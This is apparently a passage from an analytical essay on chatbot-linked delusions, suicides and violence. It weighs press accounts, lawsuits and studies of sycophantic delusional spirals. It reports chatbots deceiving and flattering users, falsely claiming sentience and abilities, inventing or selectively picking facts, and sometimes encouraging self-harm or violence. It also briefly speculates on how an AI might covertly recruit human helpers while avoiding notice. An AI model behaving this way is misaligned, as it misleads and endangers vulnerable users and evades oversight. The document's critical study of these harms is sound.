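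Few people hold only one kind of false belief. Brooks's supposed discovery led to a fear of spies, and Hourican's story of a conscious AI included enemies from the start. In these stories, persecution seems to explain why nobody answers or why the secret must be kept. It also makes outsiders harder to trust.

Belief in a discovery or a conscious AI leads to action more readily than a general conviction that reality is an illusion, because the user has a discovery to announce or an AI to protect. In all 14 cases that the BBC heard, the user was drawn into a joint quest with the chatbot, such as setting up a company or defending the chatbot from attack. Romance can also lead to action, though Small mostly waited.

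The cases also vary in severity. The people in Morrin's 17 cases had clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker near Bristol whom The Observer interviewed, was more seriously ill. He decided that Grok was alive, stopped sleeping, saw lines of code in front of his eyes on walks and could not make himself understood. In April 2025 doctors detained him in a psychiatric facility. He had a history of trauma and had been addicted to heroin in his twenties, but he had never had psychosis before.

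### How to grade a case

A complete log is the best evidence of what happened in a conversation, followed by excerpts and then the user's memory. Excerpts are weaker than a full log because whoever picks them can change the story. UCSF's *"You're not crazy," the chatbot reassured the young woman* (2026) describes a patient who hoped to reach a digital version of her brother. ChatGPT warned her that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. In a lawsuit, OpenAI and the patient could each accurately quote only the remark that helped their case. The researchers could read the two remarks together because they had her chat logs.

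Memory is even weaker evidence, particularly when the person was barely sleeping. The BBC also interviewed a neurologist in Japan, under the name Taka, who says ChatGPT confirmed his suspicion that there was a bomb in his backpack. He may well be right about what it told him, but nobody can check, because the logs he shared include the conversation after he met the police but not the one on the train.

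Even a complete chat log records only what the user and the chatbot wrote. Evidence of what the person did, or how ill he was, has to come from witnesses, documents or a doctor. Jim's case has quite strong evidence of this kind. His partner and sister describe his decline, and his doctors now attribute the episode to his chatbot use, though they took months to make the connection.

Brooks's case has the strongest evidence of the four. He gave the Times his entire chat history, more than 3,000 pages, and the paper showed parts of it to outside experts. The mathematician Terence Tao found no merit in the formulas. Brooks's therapist and Louis both spoke to the reporters, and an OpenAI support agent wrote to Brooks that the episode showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later studied the full conversation independently.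 The lawsuit adds dated extracts, but it is one side's argument. Its account of the three weeks omits Brooks's cannabis use, which he increased as the stress grew. A psychiatrist who read the chats for the Times considered the cannabis use significant.

Small shared transcripts with NPR that include the appointment at the nature reserve and the final confrontation. Her claim that she never prompted any of it matters more for the question of cause, but in NPR's report it rests on her word. Hourican gave the BBC recordings of many of his conversations. He also filmed the drone, but the film can't show who was flying it, and he is the only source for what he did with the hammer. The Times had transcripts of the advice Torres received about drugs, but the evidence that he followed it appears to be his own account.

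Later retellings add no evidence, so ten articles about Hourican that all draw on the BBC count as one case. Retellings also often introduce mistakes. Tom's Hardware turns Torres's week into months and leaves out the condition in the answer about flying. Futurism changes Hourican's two weeks to "several weeks".

### Who gets into the papers

Press coverage favours people who have recovered, because reporters need someone who can tell the story, preferably with logs, and who now regards it as a delusion. A user who still thinks his chatbot is a captive mind has no reason to report a harm and would be hard to interview about one. Cases that ended in death usually reach the public through relatives. A user who believed in his discovery for three days and then felt embarrassed is unlikely to contact a newspaper.

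Many of the cases also come through one support group, the Human Line Project, founded by a Canadian, Etienne Brisson. It had collected 414 cases from 31 countries by the time of the BBC report. Brooks helps to lead it, Jim spoke to Brisson, and some of the BBC's interviewees belong to it. The five people in the CBS report all belong to a digital support group, according to the network's video *ChatGPT user says, "anyone could get engaged with relational chatbots"*. Futurism's *Reality Check* says that Brooks's group used to be easier to enter, and that people still in crisis got in and posted long, often AI-generated messages about their delusions. Keeping them out is sensible for a support group, but it makes the members even less representative. CNN, which joined the group's chat, said in a report carried by KION that it had not independently confirmed the members' stories.

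Press coverage can also shape the accounts that follow it. WAER (2026) reports that a man called James, who thought he had to rescue his chatbot, began to recover while reading about Brooks. Hourican's recovery began in much the same way. This help is especially valuable, but the coverage also gives people a ready-made outline for their own story. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a former patient describes a standard sequence of everyday help, a cracked worldview and then a sense of being special. The cases may really follow that course, but similar accounts are weaker evidence of it when people have read one another's.

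Because of this bias, press reports cannot show how common such cases are or how they usually end, though they are still good evidence that such cases exist.

### Belief, action and the problem of cause

There is good evidence that all four people believed the story, because they acted as if it were true, in private and at some loss to themselves. Whether all four had delusions in the strict sense is less clear, because Brooks gave up the belief soon after Gemini contradicted him, and Small did so after a second wasted journey. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read Brooks's chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. This disagreement matters little for the threshold, because ChatGPT was steering what Brooks believed and did, which is individual capture under either diagnosis.

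They also pass the test of *action*, though not equally. Torres put his health at risk, and Hourican went out armed and ready to hurt someone. Brooks damaged his reputation and his work. Small lost little by her two trips, but she gave up most of her waking hours for weeks. The evidence that a chatbot sold to the public can get an adult to do something drastic within days or weeks now includes these four cases and no longer depends on a single engineer with unusual religious views.

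*Cause* is harder to establish, because there was another possible factor in every case. Torres was taking ketamine, Brooks was using cannabis, Hourican was grieving and Small already believed in past lives. The UCSF patient had no history of psychosis, but she was short of sleep, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. UCSF's article raises the possibility that such people would have fallen ill anyway, and that the chatbot made the illness start sooner or become more severe. Transcripts can't rule that out, or show how many other users were told that an idea of theirs was brilliant and did not become delusional.

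Chat logs can show where a particular idea came from. Torres raised the idea of the simulation, but ChatGPT introduced the Breakers. Brooks offered a vague thought about time and numbers, and ChatGPT told him that it had broken real encryption and that he should warn people. Without ChatGPT, he would almost certainly not have written to the National Security Agency that May. But his 3,000 pages of logs cannot show whether he would have had some other kind of crisis.

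## Emotional dependence, suicide and violence

Torres, Brooks, Small and Hourican lived to describe what happened to them. Other people have died, or set out to kill, after weeks or months of talking to a chatbot. Most of the evidence about them comes from courts, and it varies greatly in quality. A judge makes findings after both sides have had a chance to challenge the evidence. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives one side's account, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. A judge who allows a complaint to go forward usually assumes that its claims are true, so that ruling doesn't establish what happened.

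The chatbot's role also differs from case to case. It can deepen the user's isolation as a companion, fail to intervene when the user reveals a plan, or propose or endorse a plan. Only proposing or endorsing a plan comes close to persuasion, and even then the chatbot may only be encouraging what the user had already decided, so it matters who raised the idea first. A chatbot that fails to intervene has not persuaded the user, just as a diary doesn't persuade its owner to carry out the plans written in it. A company may well have a duty to build something that responds better than a diary, but failing to do so is evidence of negligence, not of an AI's power to get people to do things.

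### Jaswant Singh Chail: the Windsor Castle plot

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told them he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. He pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act, and a judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days before sentencing him. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the judge's conclusions, and no other case here has comparable findings.

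Most importantly, Chail's plan was months older than his first conversation with Sarai, and his illness may have been older too. He told a psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. That spring he applied for police and military jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Hilliard was sure that Chail was not psychotic when he made the applications, and found that the idea of killing the Queen was not a product of mental illness. The psychosis began in September at the earliest and built on his existing preoccupations.

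Sarai's replies both encouraged and discouraged Chail. He told it on 5 December that he was an assassin. When he asked eight days later whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so, much as ChatGPT later reassured Brooks. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it endorsed the idea, telling him that this would be all right. But on 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that account and linked no other reply to a change in Chail's conduct.

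The attachment probably did more harm than any single answer. Chail told one psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive, and Hilliard found that he had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app. Chail had doubts, and once suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming. It replied that it was "a robot through and through", but the next day it told him their love was real. As with Small, the chatbot's truthful reply made little difference.

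Two psychiatrists who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic, but a third, instructed by the prosecution, did not. The prosecution's psychiatrist still thought the app's supportive replies might have reinforced Chail's intentions, and one of the Broadmoor doctors thought the app seemed to have encouraged a lonely and suicidal man. Hilliard did not decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the app. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, starting in Broadmoor, and a further five years on licence. Chail was the only defendant, so the court did not need to consider whether Replika's maker was at fault.

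### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders. According to Fortune (2026), the case concerned sexualised conversations between Setzer and a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Setzer had been struggling with his mental health (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

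Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as free speech. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On 7 January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that they also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court papers do not disclose. The filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or, with good cause, reopen the case.

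In the allegation of a sexualised attachment, the chatbot is mainly a companion. Some of the settled suits went further and alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. The suits were settled without any admission, so all of this remains unproven and no jury will see the full logs.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024, according to Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint*. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, as a companion, drew him away from "his real-life support system" (lawsuit quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). As a listener, it allegedly continued the conversations even though OpenAI's systems had detected how serious they were (Fortune, 2025). As a speaker, it allegedly acted as a "suicide coach" and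 offered to help him write a note.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* summarises its court filing, which argues that Raine misused ChatGPT, broke its terms of service and ignored several prompts to seek help. The complaint includes some of Raine's conversations with ChatGPT. Both sides may be describing real messages, since ChatGPT could have urged him to get help on one day and offered to draft his suicide note on another. Offering to draft the note would have been far worse than not responding. But helping someone carry out a decision is different from leading him to it, and the complaint also describes Raine's earlier suicide attempts. A jury would need the whole log, in chronological order, to judge whether ChatGPT's replies made him more determined.

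*Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) also recalls a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had identified her account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered alerting the police. The company banned her, but she got around the ban by using a second account. The case raises questions about monitoring and the duty to warn, but it is not evidence of persuasion, because nothing in O'Brien's report suggests that ChatGPT proposed the attack.

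### Stein-Erik Soelberg

According to police, in early August 2025 Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut (Fortune, 2025). All the information about ChatGPT's role comes from the lawsuits and from conversations Soelberg had posted on social media.

His estate alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. It also alleges that ChatGPT eventually convinced him his mother was trying to kill him. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports a further claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill her, but the passages it quotes from the complaint support only the narrower claim that ChatGPT endorsed his belief that she was a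 danger to him.

That would still be serious, because it is the same kind of change as turning a head of state against a longtime adviser, and a person who holds such a belief may act on it without further instruction. But the suspicion seems to have started with Soelberg himself. In its complaint, his estate describes "a delusional world that Mr. Soelberg was more than ready to believe", but also insists that the deaths would not have happened without ChatGPT. Both could be true. The case of a man who was already vulnerable is weak evidence that a chatbot could do the same to someone who was not.

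The published logs are incomplete, and Soelberg chose them. Adams's estate says OpenAI is withholding the full history and citing a confidentiality agreement, according to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*. In a statement carried in Briefly's *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in murder-suicide*, OpenAI says it is continuing to work on making ChatGPT recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support.

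Courts can force a company to hand over chat logs. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers her former boyfriend's logs and kept his account blocked, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. The woman feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Sam Altman in a California state court on 11 December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) calls it the first case against an AI company over harm to a third party. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court on 29 December over his suicide, according to the Daily Journal (2026). OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss that suit or pause it in favour of the state case, but the judge refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned in part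 that encouraging someone to harm others and encouraging them to harm themselves are not necessarily the same question. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had done either.

### Jonathan Gavalas

On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in California over the death of his son Jonathan. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* gives the case number and describes the 42-page complaint. If the complaint is accurate, this is the clearest case so far of persuasion coming from the chatbot itself.

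Jonathan Gavalas, 36, lived in Florida and worked with his father in the family's debt-relief business. He was going through a divorce, and the family's lawyer told O'Brien he went to Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games. He used its voice version and came to treat it as his wife. The complaint, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, alleges that Gemini convinced him it was fully conscious and that he had been chosen to free it from "digital captivity". Gemini also allegedly told him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset".

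In late September 2025, according to the lawsuit, Gavalas put on tactical gear and went armed to the area near Miami's airport. He was looking for a humanoid robot and meant to intercept a truck. His father alleges that Gemini had sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and to destroy all records and witnesses. The truck never appeared. Gavalas died by suicide on 2 October. CBS News describes excerpts from the complaint in which he said he was afraid of dying and Gemini presented death as a way for them to be together.

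Google says that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. It also concedes that "AI models are not perfect". None of this contradicts the lawsuit, since Gemini could have given him both a hotline number and a mission. The Wall Street Journal has seen chat transcripts, so the account doesn't depend on the complaint alone. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* draws on the complaint and the Journal's reporting. It reports that the missions came with real addresses and that Gavalas had no documented history of mental health problems.

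Gavalas's case closely resembles Hourican's. Both men came to believe in a conscious AI that needed their help and in powerful enemies, and both went out armed and found nobody. They used chatbots from different companies, so the pattern is less likely to come from a fault in one product. It is unclear how much of the story came from Gavalas himself. If he first suggested the captive wife or the robot body, Gemini was elaborating his fantasy, but if Gemini introduced them and then chose the place and the task, it came much closer to recruiting him.

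The court assigned the case to Judge Virginia DeMarchi and set a first case management conference for 2 June 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. There is no reported ruling on the merits. A North Carolina couple is also suing Google, alleging that Gemini on a school-issued laptop drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide. That case has moved to federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

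### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Most of the private claims against OpenAI are now combined in one proceeding. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined twelve of them, including those of the Raines, Adams's estate and Allan Brooks. The Raines and Adams's estate had opposed the move, which OpenAI supported. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also put the cases on hold until they had a trial judge. At a hearing in July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits, then about two dozen, could soon reach 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years. In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

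Nine state governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents. The eight states that sued in October allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to keep users engaged and dependent. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. All nine cases are at an early stage.

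The state suits may well succeed without showing that ChatGPT persuaded anyone. A company can mislead parents about a product that merely fails to respond when a child is in danger, and the phrase "failed to discourage" describes a failure to intervene rather than persuasion. The suits also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because the eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints.

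### Deadly acts and useful help

By the measure of *action*, these are the most extreme cases on record, because people gave up their lives or were ready to take someone else's. But that measure is useful only if the chatbot helped cause the act. Chail had his plan and his weapon before he started talking to his chatbot companion. Setzer was struggling with his mental health, and nobody has established what the chatbot contributed. The Raine and Soelberg lawsuits allege real encouragement, but Raine had already attempted suicide and Soelberg may well have been paranoid beforehand. Gavalas's trip to the airport is therefore the best evidence that a chatbot can get someone to attempt a dangerous act he would not otherwise have considered, though most of the public account comes from his father's lawyers.

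The trip is better evidence about recruitment than his death is. An AI that wanted human help would need its helpers to stay alive, keep their jobs and seem normal to their colleagues, perhaps for years. Someone in a visible crisis can give very little help. A death also brings in police, relatives, reporters and lawyers who try to get the chat logs, and an AI trying to work unnoticed would want to avoid that.

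Despair also makes self-destruction a poor measure of how persuasive a chatbot is. People are normally very reluctant to die, but a suicidal person is already less reluctant, and a push that would have no effect on most people might be enough. It doesn't follow that the same push would make him steal a password or lie to his employer, which he may have no wish to do.

Human organisations sometimes recruit people who die in the attempt, such as suicide bombers. These attacks can be very useful to the organisation, which picks the target and provides the plan. Chail, however, chose the Queen himself, and Soelberg killed the person he lived with. Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas a target and a plan, but the truck he was supposed to stop never came.

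Lawsuits are also unlikely to reveal people who were useful helpers to a chatbot. Families sue over deaths, but a user who quietly did favours for a chatbot and went on with his life would have no injury to sue over, and might not know that anything was wrong.

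## How a conversation builds conviction

Lawyers and reporters quote only a few messages, which show little about how a user became certain or how much the user and the chatbot each contributed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected complete chat logs from 19 people who say chatbots harmed them psychologically. They call a long exchange a "delusional spiral" when the user and chatbot reinforce each other until the user is confident of something false.

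The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067, and one user accounts for more than 121,000 messages over about 19 months. Many of the 19 users came through the Human Line Project support group, and others had already appeared in the press. The sample therefore shares the bias of the press reports. It also includes nobody who talked to a chatbot as much and stayed well, so it can't show which features of the conversations made them go wrong.

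### What the chatbots wrote

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 labels for things a message might contain, such as a declaration of love or a claim to be conscious. A language model labelled every message, and the researchers checked its work on a sample of 560. The model matched the majority view of three human raters 78 per cent of the time, a kappa of 0.566 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters agreed with each other only slightly more (0.613), because it is often unclear whether a message is sincere, playful or metaphorical.

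On average, 37.5 per cent of the chatbot's messages attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas, and 21.2 per cent implied that the chatbot was sentient. The sentience figure is much more reliable. In the sample, the human raters agreed with 13 of the model's 14 flags for sentience but only 4 of its 13 flags for grand significance, so the true share of grandiose messages could be well below 37.5 per cent.

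Ordinary flattery was even more common. Moore and colleagues found some form of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages. They say the most common form was summarizing the user's words, at 36.3 per cent, but simple affirmation reaches 65 per cent in their table of counts. A typical reply restated what the user had said, praised it and added that it had enormous implications. Brooks got a similar reply when he remarked that physics seemed two-dimensional.

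After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative point. Claims of sentience, claims to abilities the chatbot lacked and claims of grand significance also tended to precede longer conversations. It is unclear whether such messages prolong conversations or are more likely to appear in ones that would have been long anyway.

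The chatbots tended to follow the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The paper reports romantic messages in all 19 logs, but also says that 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest. The lower number matches the count of users who sent at least five romantic messages.

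The researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which they expressed thoughts of violence. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. They discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of the violent cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3 per cent. These percentages are roughly the shares of user messages that were followed by at least one such reply within the next three messages.

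The text of an earlier version of the paper also gives 17 per cent as the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violence. This is probably the figure for discouragement, put there by mistake, because the chart in that version and the summary of the published paper both give 33.3 per cent for encouragement. Even 33.3 per cent is a rough estimate, because human raters agreed with the model on only 3 of the 10 sampled messages it had flagged as encouraging violence, and only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages.

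One user believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested he first try to resurrect her, and said that if he still wanted to burn them afterwards, he should do it "with her beside you". The reply is appalling, but the wish to kill came from the user. According to Futurism, Moore described such exchanges as "edge cases" even in this group.

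### A loop with two sides

A chat log full of agreement could mean that the user is developing a delusion on his own while the chatbot echoes it, or that each is pushing the other further than either would have gone alone.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue for the second account in *Technological folie à deux*. Their title borrows a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In their theory, a user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats it as reasonable. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and comes back with a stronger version. Because a language model adapts its replies to the conversation so far, its next reply goes further too. The result is an "echo chamber of one", in which the chatbot amplifies the user's own interpretation.

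People bring their own biases to this loop. They prefer evidence that supports what they already think, and they readily attribute a mind to anything that converses well. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be most dangerous for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated people, who have fewer friends to check an idea with and more time for the chatbot. Two of them work in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The group also says that many aspects of the proposal are speculative and nobody knows how common the loop is.

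The researchers illustrated the theory with 300 simulated conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both parts, starting from a user who wonders whether colleagues left him out of lunch on purpose. The researchers gave the user one of five levels or kinds of suspicion and the chatbot one of six styles of reply, then had another copy of the model rate each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid answer from the other. This shows that the loop can run between two language models instructed to play these parts, but a real person might have lost interest or asked his colleagues what happened.

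*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs from the same 19 real users. A language model marked whether each message endorsed a delusion; 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' did. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely to be delusional, with an effect that fades turn by turn. This model estimates four kinds of influence: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each side's on its own later messages.

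The user's influence on the chatbot was by far the strongest at first but faded quickly. At the fitted rates, about 5 per cent of it was left after two more turns by the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on the user started much weaker but lasted longer, with about 18 per cent left after two more turns by the user. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, with 58 per cent left after two turns.

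That last influence also had the largest total effect. Averaged over all the chatbots' messages, it roughly tripled the odds of a delusional reply, while each of the other three raised the odds of a delusional message by 27 to 48 per cent. Flattery alone would not produce this pattern. A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation, including its own earlier messages, so once it has told a user that he has broken real encryption, the most natural continuation is more of the same story.

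This helps explain why Gemini rejected Brooks's supposed discovery when given the story in a new conversation but not when continuing the existing one, and why ChatGPT's apology to Micky Small didn't last.

Mehta and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it fitted the logs much worse. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict the user's next ones, even after accounting for the user's earlier messages. This is better evidence than a list of alarming quotations, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the user. Suppose a user becomes manic one evening and starts writing faster and more excitedly, without writing anything delusional. The chatbot may match his tone and produce the first delusional message. His delusional message would then follow the chatbot's, even though his mania led to both. An experiment could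 rule this out, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

The labels also record what a user wrote, which may differ from what he believed. One of the 19 users began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. At some point in between, presumably nobody, including the user, could have said whether he believed what he was writing.

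### The arithmetic of agreement

It is tempting to conclude that people who spiral are simply bad at weighing evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, argue that good reasoning is not enough to protect them. They simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and gave her a chatbot that tends to agree with her. Their example is a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

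1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with probability 0.7, and otherwise says that they are safe.
2. The bot privately draws two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines about a new study and about a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. The bot chooses what to report.
4. The user hears the report and updates her belief.

In the simulation vaccines are in fact safe. Each fact points towards safety with probability 3/5 and towards danger with probability 2/5, and if vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be the other way round. When the user hears a fact that points to danger, she should therefore multiply her odds on danger by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. When she hears one that points to safety, she should divide them by 1.5. She starts at even odds, so after *n* more reports of danger than of safety,

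odds on danger = 1.5ⁿ.

A single report of danger raises the user's confidence in the falsehood from 50 to 60 per cent. Her confidence reaches 77 per cent when reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by three, 88 per cent when the lead is five, 98.9 per cent when it is eleven, and 99.2 per cent, or odds of about 130 to 1, when it is twelve. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when a user passes 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds, because a person that sure might act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

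An impartial bot reports one of its two facts at random, so only 40 per cent of its reports point to danger. The chance that reports of danger ever get twelve ahead is then (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. The sycophantic bot instead makes whichever report will most increase the user's confidence in what she has just said, and invents a fact if it has to. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the bot did this, from never to always in steps of a tenth, and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. (They cite tests of leading models that put the real rate at 50 to 70 per cent.)

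Catastrophic spirals became significantly more common even when the bot flattered users in only a tenth of rounds. When it flattered them in every round, half became convinced of the falsehood and half became just as sure of the truth, because the bot had agreed with whatever they happened to say at the start.

The researchers also tested a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every setting. Its errors pushed the user in different directions, while the sycophantic bot's errors kept pushing her the way she already leaned.

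### Why true facts can mislead

Stopping the bot from inventing things reduced the number of delusional spirals but didn't eliminate them, because the bot could still choose which true fact to report.

A truthful bot that always flatters chooses which fact to report based on what the user says, which depends on what she already believes. Each of the bot's two facts points to danger with probability 2/5, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can therefore back her up 64 per cent of the time. If she says that they are safe, it will report danger only when both facts point that way, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

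When a user thinks the danger is as likely as not, these figures average out to 40 per cent, the same as for an impartial bot, so the typical user begins by drifting towards the truth. But once she is more than about 71 per cent confident of the danger, she can expect over half of the reports to support it. She passes that point when she has seen three more reports for the danger than against it. After that, she tends to move further from the truth, even though every report is true. Her only mistake is to assume that the bot picks its facts at random.

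The simulated user also has nobody else to ask. Suppose she always says vaccines are dangerous. The truthful bot then gives her 64 reports of danger for every 36 of safety. At that rate, reports of danger take about 43 rounds on average to build a lead of twelve, so she is convinced before the conversation is half over. Now suppose a friend also tells her one true fact each round, chosen at random. The friend's facts point to safety more often than not, so reaching the same lead takes about 150 rounds. This supports Dohnány and colleagues' worry about isolation and fits the case of Brooks, who escaped his delusion after consulting Gemini.

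### Why a warning does not fully protect

The other remedy Chandra and colleagues tested was to warn the user. The warned user knows that the bot may flatter her but not how often, so she has to work out from its replies both whether vaccines are safe and how far to trust the bot.

Suppose first that a user knows the bot flatters her in exactly half of the rounds, inventing facts when necessary, and that she has just said vaccines are dangerous. If they are dangerous, she will hear support for her view 80 per cent of the time, because the bot agrees in every flattering round and in 60 per cent of the others. If they are safe, she will still hear it 70 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore weak evidence, and multiplies her odds by 8/7, or about 1.14, instead of the 1.5 it would be without flattery. She would need 35 confirmations in a row to pass 99 per cent certainty. A contradiction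 would still count in full, because a flattering reply never contradicts her.

But a long enough run of weak evidence can still mislead the user. In the simulations, warned users had far fewer catastrophic spirals than unwarned users. When the bot flattered them in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds, however, they still had significantly more than with an impartial bot. Above 50 per cent, the rate fell because very frequent flattery is easy to detect. The truthful bot was harder to detect and caused more spirals among warned users than the bot that invented facts, probably because carefully selected true facts look much like ordinary evidence.

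This remaining risk is small, however. If a user starts at even odds and accurately understands how the bot might behave, she will reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over all the rates of flattery she considered possible. This limit follows from probability theory and holds no matter how the bot selects its facts. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are small but argue that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots, which is fair as a point about public health.

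The simulation is less convincing as an explanation of the best-known cases. Chandra and colleagues note that both Torres and Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but carried on anyway. An ideal reasoner with the same suspicion would very rarely have ended up certain. Every round of the simulation also brings a new fact, whereas ChatGPT's fiftieth assurance to Brooks that his discovery was real added almost no information to the first, so an ideal reasoner would have given it almost no weight.

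The model therefore shows that someone who trusts a chatbot can reason well and still be misled, so the risk isn't limited to fools. But the people in the reported cases may not have reasoned well. The model leaves out lack of sleep, drugs, loneliness and the pleasure of being told one is a genius, and some of these probably contributed a lot to their delusions.

### Flattery and certainty in experiments

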